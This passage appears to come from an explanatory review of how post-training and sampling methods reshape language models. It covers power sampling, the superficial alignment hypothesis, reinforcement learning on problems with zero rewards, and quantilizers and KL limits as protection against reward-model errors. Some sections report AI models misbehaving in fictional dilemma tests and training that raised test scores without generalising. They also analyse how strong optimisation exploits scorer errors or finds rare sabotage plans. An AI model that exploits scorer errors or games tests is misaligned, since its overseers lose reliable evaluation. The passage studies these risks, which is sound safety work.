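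Ji and colleagues also test majority voting, a much simpler method. Drawing 16 answers from the same model and taking the most common one gives 78.9% on MATH500, ahead of both power samplers and level with GRPO. Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits math problems better than essays.

Results on newer models are mixed. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that the original sampler does worse than ordinary decoding on most of their benchmarks for Qwen3.5-9B. They attribute this to strongly sharpened samplers getting stuck on a plausible but wrong line of reasoning, and to earlier implementations that could shorten a draft but never lengthen it again. Their method runs several samplers in parallel at different values of α and swaps drafts between neighbouring ones, so that the less sharpened samplers can explore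 while the most sharpened one refines. On recent problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, Qwen3-8B scores 78.3% with this method, compared with 72.7% with ordinary decoding and 74.0% after GRPO.

These gains are smaller than Karan and Du's, and they start from a model its developer had already post-trained. They show that a fixed model can do better than its default output suggests, but they are weaker evidence about how much a model learns during pretraining.

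In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) examined three of these samplers, including Karan and Du's, and concluded that none draws from the power distribution at realistic budgets. When α is large, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts almost any rewrite that is more probable and rejects almost any that is less probable, so the sampler just climbs towards probable text. If that is all it does, a cruder method should work about as well.

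Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature drafts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With this method, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 63.1% for low temperature alone and 70.6% for the strongest power sampler they tested. Plain best-of-n, which chooses the draft with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%.

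They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution itself. This gave the best results of any method on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it barely beat low temperature on MATH500 and did slightly worse on GPQA. On the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, it failed completely because the model collapsed into very short outputs.

The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution. The earlier thousand-token answer, with probability 0.9 per token, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A useless ten-word reply with probability 10⁻⁶ is about 10⁴⁰ times as probable, and with α = 4 that ratio becomes about 10¹⁵⁹. Good long answers can make up for this in the base distribution by being extremely numerous, but the power distribution penalises spreading probability over many wordings. If a kind of answer has total probability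 c, spread evenly over K wordings, its weight under the power distribution is c^α / K^(α−1). With α = 4, having ten times as many wordings divides that weight by a thousand. Existing samplers avoid the collapse only because they don't fully reach the power distribution they target.

This critique weakens the superficial alignment hypothesis only a little. The gains on MATH500 remain, and simple selection by the model's own probabilities recovers most of them. The critique does undermine the idea that the power distribution is the right target, and therefore any hope that sampling from it more accurately will keep producing better answers.

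Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening can also hurt majority voting. They tested three models on three benchmarks, taking a majority vote among eight samples with and without sharpening at α = 4. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine cases, by as much as 18.5 points, even though it can raise the total probability of correct answers.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the right answer has three wordings with probability 0.10 each, one wrong answer has a single wording with probability 0.20, and fifty other wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. A vote over many samples picks the right answer, by 0.30 to 0.20. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the right answer to 0.40 but the main wrong one to 0.53, so the vote now picks the wrong answer. This happens because sharpening favors the most probable individual wording, even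 when the wordings of another answer have a higher combined probability.

### The gaps that critics have measured

The oldest objection is that performance keeps improving with more post-training. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, both Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to imply that performance should plateau after a few examples. Both found that performance on many tasks levels off only after a great deal of post-training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

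Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should always specify a target score, because a short program may achieve most of the improvement while the last few points take far more information. This is reasonable, but it concedes the critics' practical point, since developers care about those last few points. The improvement curves are ambiguous about the ceiling because first-try accuracy looks the same whether extra training adds an ability that the pretrained model lacked or raises an answer's probability from, say, 20% to 80%. A handful of samples and a good scorer could have produced the second kind of gain as well.

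Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the deeper part directly. They define knowledge as superficial if a model can acquire it through changes to its last layer alone, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They trained a new last layer for the pretrained Llama 2 to imitate Llama 2 Chat, and left the layers beneath it unchanged. They report results for the 13-billion-parameter model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative.

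| Version of Llama 2 13B | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful replies on AdvBench | True and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| With LIMA's method | 11.4% | 82% | 51% |
| With the Urial prompt | 17.7% | 5% | 50% |
| With a new last layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Chat version | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new last layer removes all the harmful replies, so by this definition the refusals that AdvBench tests are entirely superficial. It also recovers 58% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues count the remainder as deep. They also found that the pretrained and chat models differ most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and that the new last layer removes nearly all of this difference.

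The LIMA row fits the original hypothesis poorly. Training on LIMA's examples improved truthfulness and, slightly, maths, but left the model at least as likely to help with harmful requests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful responses rose from 66% to 84%. Apparently, a thousand good examples can teach a model the format of an assistant's answers without teaching it when to refuse.

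It is less clear what the remaining gap implies about the ceiling. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to equate "superficial" with what a last layer can express, and they show that retraining only this layer yields programs that are neither short nor accurate. The comparison also uses only one reply per question. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, which asks for the total price of some pastries, the model with the new last layer sets up the right sum, 204 + 160 + 330, but gets 894 instead of 694. Only one digit is wrong, and the correct digit may well have been the second most likely. If so, drawing a few more replies and checking the arithmetic would have fixed the error. A gap in first replies is therefore an unreliable guide to what selection could achieve.

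### How far alignment training carries over

If alignment mostly selects a pattern that pretraining has already supplied, a little training towards that pattern should change behaviour well beyond the training examples. Two findings from Anthropic bear on this prediction.

Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), saw something similar in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell almost to nothing. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful because it improved test scores but showed no benefit in separate audits.

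The transfer from giving advice to acting well fits the hypothesis, since it is hard to see how training on advice could build good conduct from nothing. The closely matched cases also selected good behaviour from the model's repertoire, but they failed, apparently because the behaviour they selected depended on how the test looked. So even if good conduct is already available in the model, rewarding examples of it does not guarantee that the model will show it elsewhere.

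Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic by December 2026. Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that the effects of alignment training often fail to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Such alignment is superficial in the ordinary, unflattering sense. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because a thin layer of selection over a large repertoire might easily work in some settings and not in others.

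This might reassure someone who wants to leave the base model fixed, because a reward model or checker that scores every output doesn't rely on a change in the weights carrying over from one situation to another. But the scorer still has to score outputs correctly in unfamiliar situations, and a learned scorer can fail to generalise just as a policy can. Neither Anthropic finding measures how much probability the starting model gave to good conduct, which would determine whether a scorer had enough good outputs to choose from.

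### Paying once or paying at every prompt

The argument that the ceiling is harmless because alignment is superficial relies on a weak inference. Even if a short program is enough to adapt the model, it doesn't follow that the model already gives good outputs a reasonable probability.

Suppose a company wants a pretrained model to answer English questions in Welsh, which the model does unprompted only once in a trillion replies. One sentence of instruction might produce Welsh every time. That sentence takes perhaps a hundred bits to specify and works for all later questions. Best-of-n with a language detector would need about a trillion draws for each question. The adaptation is trivial when measured by task complexity, but the ceiling puts it out of reach of any method that draws replies from the unprompted model.

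The same comparison works in bits. Selecting a one-in-a-trillion outcome takes about 40 bits, so doing it separately for a million questions takes 40 million bits, or five megabytes. The hundred-bit sentence achieves the same result and only has to be selected once.

A program's length sets a lower bound on the probability, but the bound is too low to be useful in practice. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a prompt's length as −log₂ of its probability, so the model would write a hundred-bit prompt by itself about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

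A high probability of good replies also doesn't guarantee that a short program can select them. If one reply in five is correct but no program simpler than an expert can tell which, selecting the correct ones is still hard. Medical advice has this problem, but proofs in a formal language don't, because a standard proof checker can select the valid ones.

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis therefore supports methods other than reweighting. LIMA's fine-tuning changes the weights, as do the training examples and adapters in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' longer programs, and Urial changes the prompt. Because all of these move the ceiling, they are good reasons to think that moving it is often easy, but they don't show that it was high enough to begin with.

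Power sampling is the exception because it does work with a fixed distribution, but it helps most where the base model already does fairly well. The pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves half of MATH500 with a single ordinary sample, so the right answer to many of those problems was never rare. Where the right answer is rare, sharpening usually makes it even less likely. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a million and a standard mistake has a probability of one half, the odds against the proof are 500,000 to one, and sharpening with α = 4 raises them to about 6 × 10²² to one. Pass@k comparisons between trained models and their base models can test whether the trained models succeed on such problems.

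Even where power sampling works well, training tends to require less compute in the long run. Karan and Du estimate that running their sampler on a set of questions takes roughly as much inference compute as one pass of GRPO over the same number of questions, with eight attempts at each. After training, the model answers each question with the ordinary amount of compute, while the sampler needs nearly nine times as much for every answer. Tomihari and Sato generate outputs by power sampling and train the model to imitate them. The resulting model can match or beat the sampler with much less compute per answer. A developer who expects many users therefore has good reason to change the weights, even if they are convinced that alignment is superficial.

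## The case that the ceiling is a limitation that training must overcome

The main complaint against selecting from a fixed model is that the model never learns. Best-of-n may draw a million samples to find one good proof, but the model is then no better at proving the next theorem, or even the same one again. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares such a model to a student who keeps guessing at a hard assignment and can never absorb the ideas behind it. Some search programs put earlier attempts into the prompt, which helps, but *CURIO* (Feng, Yu et al., 2026) points out that the model itself still learns nothing from its successes and failures. Selection also fails when good outputs are so rare that none appear among the samples.

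Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts, for about $500 per problem. One was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in which mathematicians try to lower an upper bound. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve, a search system built on a frozen model, had reached 0.380924. The trained model reached 0.380876. The method also produced a GPU program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry.

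This is good evidence for training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the method also restarted from its best earlier attempts, which a search with a frozen model can do too. The rewards were also continuous, so a slightly faster program scored slightly higher and there was usually something to learn from. A checker that only marks proofs right or wrong doesn't give this partial credit.

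### Many small tilts make one large one

Suppose a developer tilts the base model p₀, trains the weights to match the result, and uses the new model as the base for another tilt. The first two rounds give

p₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z₁

p₂(y) = p₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z₂ = p₀(y) × exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z₁ × Z₂)

and after k rounds

pₖ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β) / (Z₁ × … × Zₖ)

Tilting the model k times at β gives the same result as tilting the original model once at β/k, because the normalizing constants (the Zs) multiply into a single constant. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* and note that repeating the tilt cannot add to the exact support.

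The rounds still help, because each one draws its samples from a better model than the last. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, the reward is 1 for showing it and 0 otherwise, and each round uses 10,000 samples. With a β of about 0.43, each round multiplies the odds of the behaviour by ten.

| Round | Chance per sample at the start | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
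|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 99 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 9% | 909 | over 99.9% |

After the sixth round, the model shows the behaviour half the time. A single, stronger tilt has the same target, but sampling from the original model would take about a million draws for each success.

Shu and colleagues prove that resampling from the updated model finds a success more often than the same number of draws from the original. In this example, the six batches would almost certainly find one, while 60,000 draws from p₀ would have a 6% chance. But the proof assumes that every tilt is exact, and a real update can use only the samples it has. In 99 runs out of 100, the first batch (first row) contains no success, so the algorithm has nothing to tilt toward. The second round then starts at one in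 a million again.

Suppose the developer keeps drawing batches until one contains a success, and that one success is enough for a tenfold update. The six rounds then take about 1.16 million samples on average, and the first round accounts for about a million of them. Training needs as many samples as best-of-n to find its first success, but far fewer to find later ones.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, find the same split in the general case. They measure coverage by the expected number of draws needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. With exact tilts, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of this number, while the number of samples in their guarantees grows in proportion to it. If the chance of drawing a best response falls from one in a million to one in a billion, training takes 50% more rounds, but the guarantees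 require a thousand times as many samples.

Real training can also do worse than the formula. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so best-of-n would find it in a handful of draws. But REINFORCE, the simple algorithm underlying GRPO, drives that answer's probability almost to zero and then needs enormously many steps to recover it. The average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse, but it can be prevented by repeatedly resetting the penalty so that it measures drift from the latest model.

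This example depends on answers being able to earn partial credit. With one prompt and rewards of only 0 and 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so it cannot rise while that probability falls. The example therefore doesn't by itself explain why the RLVR models that Wu and colleagues studied stopped solving some questions.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO shows clearly why missing successes are a problem. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). This gives each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If every answer in the group fails, every advantage is zero, and the reward from that group has no effect on the weights.

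Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G independent answers contains both right and wrong ones, where p is the chance that each is right:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

When reinforcement learning samples eight answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99% if the model gets each answer right half the time, about 8% if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and eight in a million if it succeeds one time in a million. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task.

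Such prompts are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a standard training set. Even with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. They tried three obvious remedies on the hard problems: a bonus for randomness, larger updates on rare successes, and an objective that rewards pass@k directly. None made noticeably more problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the first two also made the model's outputs increasingly random.

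Failures can carry some information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* that when a model was about to solve a prompt for the first time, it tended to fail in a recognisable way, with more uncertainty at the start of the answer. Penalising those failures more heavily pushes the model towards alternatives while it is still uncertain, and this improved pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025.

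But "unsolved" in their analysis means no success in 64 attempts. In one set of replays, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. Many of these prompts probably had a success rate of around one or two per cent. The signal seems unlikely to help with prompts whose success rate is one in a million.

Longer training and partial credit can sometimes extend what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports programming problems on which a model failed every initial attempt, then suddenly began to succeed after hundreds or thousands of training steps. A warm-up phase with more finely graded rewards helped, again by letting the model learn from partial success before it had solved a problem completely.

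### What easy prompts can teach

The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, so raising the probability of a good answer to one question doesn't change the probabilities of answers to any other. But training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so practice on easy prompts can make success on hard ones more likely.

Suppose a hard proof needs ten correct uses of a technique, and the model gets each use right a quarter of the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. On exercises that need the technique only once, the model succeeds 25% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning many successes to reinforce. If practice on these exercises raises the success rate per use to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. Running best-of-n on the exercises would have solved them too, but the success rate on the proof would have stayed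 at one in a million.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a path-finding task in which the model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. Four reinforcement learning methods, some designed for sparse rewards, all failed to earn any reward. Methods that give credit for individual steps didn't help, because they judge a step by whether continuations from it succeed, and none did.

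Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on these five-by-five graphs got about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones right. Training on both sizes raised this to about 85%.

The easy problems have to require the same skill as the hard ones. When trained on graphs with two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When trained on graphs with five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. Neither kind of training helped with the large graphs. Training on every size at once worked, so developers don't have to guess the right difficulty.

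Results in mathematics are much more mixed. When Qu and colleagues trained on a mix of 256 easy and 256 hard problems, performance on the hard ones improved faster at first than with hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. They attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards. Even using a closely related easy problem only partly removed the effect. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on the two easiest levels of a greatest-common-divisor task raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, and that such gains level off.

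More encouragingly, *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training only on algorithmic tasks improved performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. The order of training also seems to matter. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained on small logic puzzles before larger ones averaged 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when trained on both sizes together and 31.0% before training.

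Studies also disagree on how hard the training problems should be. *Question Begets Question* (2026) compares ways of generating new maths problems from old ones. The model kept improving to the end of training when trained on problems based on ones it had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, but its performance peaked and then declined when they were based on ones it had solved 1 to 7 times. By contrast, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved, though the model gradually forgot how to solve easier ones.

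The graph task is a favourable case for transfer, since the same procedure solves it at every size. Two competition problems may have little in common beyond algebra. Transfer between prompts is an advantage of training over reweighting, but a developer cannot count on it for any particular hard problem.

### Help from outside

When none of the model's own attempts succeed, a developer can supply a worked solution. Grading an attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, because the grade will almost certainly be "wrong". A worked solution immediately provides what would take about a million samples to find.

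Qu and colleagues put only the opening of a human-written solution into the prompt, let the model finish the problem, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They never train the model to reproduce the human text. Training mixes prompts with and without this hint, and the improvement carries over to problems without it. On competition benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to 83%. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a related method, which takes problems that a model fails in all 64 attempts and rewrites them in easier forms. What the model learns from the easier forms transfers to the original problems.

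An environment, instead of a teacher, can supply what a model lacks. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), models wrote their own tasks and a code interpreter supplied the labels. The starting model scored zero on an exam of 889 items. After three generations, three separate runs got 67, 83 and 59 items right, each less than 10%. The exam used only each model's most probable answer, so the starting model's zero doesn't show that correct answers were rare among its samples. The result is modest evidence that feedback from running code can add something to a model without a teacher.

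### A curriculum at the edge of reach

In a June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues combine a little teaching with reinforcement learning. They train in rounds. At the start of each round, they sample up to 256 answers to every training problem from the current model and record how many it takes to get the first correct one, averaged over three runs. They call problems solved only after more than 32 answers "Frontier" and those not solved within 256 "Beyond".

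They then choose a few Frontier and Beyond problems close to the boundaries of those groups and prompt a teacher model for worked solutions with a clear chain of reasoning, a check halfway through, a look at an alternative approach and a final consistency check. Each round uses only 20 to 43 of these solutions, or 60 to 103 per model over three rounds. They briefly train the model to imitate the solutions through supervised fine-tuning, then apply GRPO on problems that are mostly hard but include enough solvable ones to produce a training signal. They measure the boundary again in the next round.

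Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The table gives each model's pass@256, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Base | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
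| Average | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

The curriculum raises pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models and 10.3 over ordinary RLVR, which on average leaves it about the same as in the base models. That is a large gain from at most a hundred or so worked solutions per model.

The model also learned to solve some problems that the teacher never demonstrated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 113 Beyond problems in its training set of 1,948, and by the end it could solve 77 of them within 256 attempts. The teacher had demonstrated at most 60 Beyond problems, so at least 17 became solvable without being demonstrated, though luck in sampling may account for a few. In the first round, GRPO used only Beyond problems, yet the number of problems that the model solved on the first draw in all three runs rose from 141 to 1,070.

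These results call for caution. Most of the curriculum's advantage over ordinary RLVR comes from Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, which ordinary RLVR made worse than they were before training. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves a model's average by more than a point. Cai and colleagues report that 226 of 538 problems unsolved by the base models became solvable, but these counts don't fully match their pass@256 figures, which are safer to rely on.

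Some of the base scores are strangely low, too. Qwen3-8B solves no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt here and only 23.3% within 256 attempts, whereas Theodoropoulos and colleagues measured 72.7% for Qwen3-8B with ordinary decoding on recent AIME problems. Different model versions or a tight limit on answer length might explain the gap. Qu and colleagues warn that a length limit makes easy problems look hard, and that models can overcome it in training by learning to write shorter solutions. If that happened here, part of the boundary's shift came from the length limit. The Qwen2.5 models usually write shorter answers, so this concern applies less to their gains.

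The biggest gap in the evidence is that no experiment separates the effect of the teacher's worked solutions from that of the reinforcement learning. Either the solutions or GRPO on well-chosen problems might have produced most of the improvement alone.

### Whether outside help concedes the point

Someone who believes in the ceiling can accept all of Cai and colleagues' results. The worked solutions came from another model, so the gains don't show that the base model's own samples would have been enough. If anything, the need for a teacher confirms that selecting from those samples would not have worked. This reply is correct, but it is a weak objection to training because it concedes that reweighting has the limit its critics complain about. A developer who needs the hard proof has little reason to care whether the missing idea came from the base model.

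The path-finding result is harder to reconcile with the ceiling because no teacher was involved. The model generated every attempt, and a program checked the answers. The checker supplied information, but best-of-n with the same checker would have found nothing on the large graphs, however well it did on the small ones, so the difference came from changing the weights.

A hint in the prompt, by contrast, can raise the ceiling without training. But someone would then have to supply a new hint for every problem, whereas Qu and colleagues' training lets the model do without hints.

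*Cog-DRIFT* notes that the hardest problems may be beyond human experts as well as models, so there may be no teacher who can supply a solution. For a theorem that nobody has proved, a developer can still train the model with easier problems, partial credit and a proof checker, but the first complete proof has to come from the model's own attempts.

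## The case that the ceiling is a safety feature

A method that struggles to produce outputs the base model almost never writes will struggle with rare sabotage plans as well as rare proofs. This matters because scorers make mistakes, and strong selection tends to find outputs that score well because of them. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A developer who trusts the base model's ordinary behaviour more than the scorer may therefore want to limit how far optimising for the score can move the system away from that behaviour.

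One way to set the limit is to cap the ratio between an output's new probability and its base probability. Another is to cap the KL divergence, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent built around the ratio cap and called it a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), a MIRI announcement, illustrates the problem it addresses with a stock trader. If an agent always picks the action with the highest expected score, and its score is money, it has no reason to avoid crashing the market along the way.

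A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities. With f = 1 it imitates the human, and as f approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the base distribution's support.

Suppose each action y also has a cost c(y), never negative, which the score leaves out and the designer may not even know. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of p(y)/f and every other action zero. So q(y) is never more than p(y)/f, and

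sum over all y of q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/f) × sum over all y of p(y) × c(y)

Sampling from the top-scoring 10% of the base distribution causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as sampling from the whole distribution. This bound holds however badly the scores were chosen, because the proof doesn't depend on them.

No looser rule gives the same guarantee. If a method raises the probability of some action by more than a factor of 1/f, then under a cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action, the expected cost also rises by more than that factor. A designer who wants protection against every possible cost function therefore has to stay within the cap. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under the cap by putting as much probability as it allows on the top-ranked actions.

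Because best-of-n can't multiply any output's probability by more than n, its expected cost is likewise at most n times the base model's. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. If no two outputs have the same score, let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability

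F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

This makes best-of-n a slightly blurred quantilizer: the best of ten draws falls outside the top 10% about 35% of the time.

The guarantee depends on a safe base distribution, and harmful text in the pretraining data is one reason to doubt that a language model provides one. Even with a safe base, the bound may be weak. Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a crash on any trade, and a crash would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost is $1 per trade, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has an expected cost of at most $100 per trade, while a maximiser has no such limit. But if a good trade earns $50, the bound doesn't show that the quantilizer is worth running.

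The caps also multiply over repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing the best of ten options at each of six steps can raise the probability of a sequence a million-fold. Developers have a practical reason to select step by step. Beirami and colleagues note that applying best-of-n block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller than selecting among whole responses requires.

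### A KL budget allows much more

A ratio cap of n implies a KL divergence of at most log n, because KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still make some rare events enormously more likely.

For best-of-n, researchers have long used the formula

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 10 nats for n of about 60,000. Suppose that a harmful event has a base probability of one in a million, and that the scorer mistakenly ranks it above everything else. The table gives the event's new probability under a quantilizer, under best-of-n (with n set by the formula), and under whichever policy makes the event as likely as the budget permits.

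| KL budget | Quantilizer | Best-of-n | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.015% | 0.04% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 5.8% | 76% |

The policy in the last column is the reward-tilted distribution for a reward of 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, with β of about 0.067 in the bottom row. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could have exactly this distribution as its target.

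If a policy produces the event with probability a, a budget of K nats requires roughly

a ≤ (K + 0.69) / log(1/p)

where p is the event's base probability. The limit tightens only with the logarithm of p. Even for an event with a base probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody would ever see in practice, 10 nats are enough to make it happen about 4% of the time. Best-of-60,000 would leave it at about six in 10⁹⁶.

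Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula is an upper bound, and that many earlier papers were wrong to treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can move this model by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the scorer ranks outputs without ties and the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. Long texts usually meet the second condition because each one is so improbable. If the scorer in the earlier example could only tell whether the event had happened, best-of-60,000 would still raise the event's probability to 5.8%, but the resulting distribution would be only 0.58 nats from the base model.

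This error is reassuring for safety, since best-of-n stays at least as close to the base model as people thought. But it complicates comparisons with reinforcement learning "at equal KL", because the formula can overstate how far best-of-n drifts from the base model.

### When the scorer makes extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine how this plays out when a reward contains mistakes. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error, and ask what happens to V as optimisation gets stronger. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every s above zero,

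exp(s × x) × Pr(X > x) → infinity as x grows

so that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Their first theorem is that if the reward X is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base model as small as you like. Raising the total probability of outputs with reward above a large threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c, gives such a policy. However large t is, these outputs add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Pr(X > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows.

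For instance, suppose the base model's reward X has Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, which gives an average of 1.5. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average and produces a KL divergence from the base model of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The second policy behaves like the base model on almost every draw, so if the extreme rewards are errors, nearly all of its apparent improvement comes from those errors.

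A ratio cap blocks both of these moves, which multiply the probability of extreme rewards by ten million and ten trillion. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post, notes that such a cap, as in a quantilizer, still yields positive utility when errors are heavy-tailed.

That holds for a fixed cap. Kwa and colleagues also consider conditioning on ever higher rewards, which amounts to shrinking a quantilizer's f towards zero. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to what it was under the base model, because nearly all the outputs that pass a very high threshold do so through error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the average ends up no worse than it was without selection. The outcome could be worse in practice if the outputs with extreme errors are also harmful.

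In theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty or conditioning on ever higher rewards raises V without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this can fail without independence. In its counterexample, V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V, yet selecting for very high rewards drives the average of V back to zero, because only mediocre outputs can have large errors.

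Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards looked roughly normal. They also searched for adversarial texts. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. But they think the errors of real reward models probably depend on true value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

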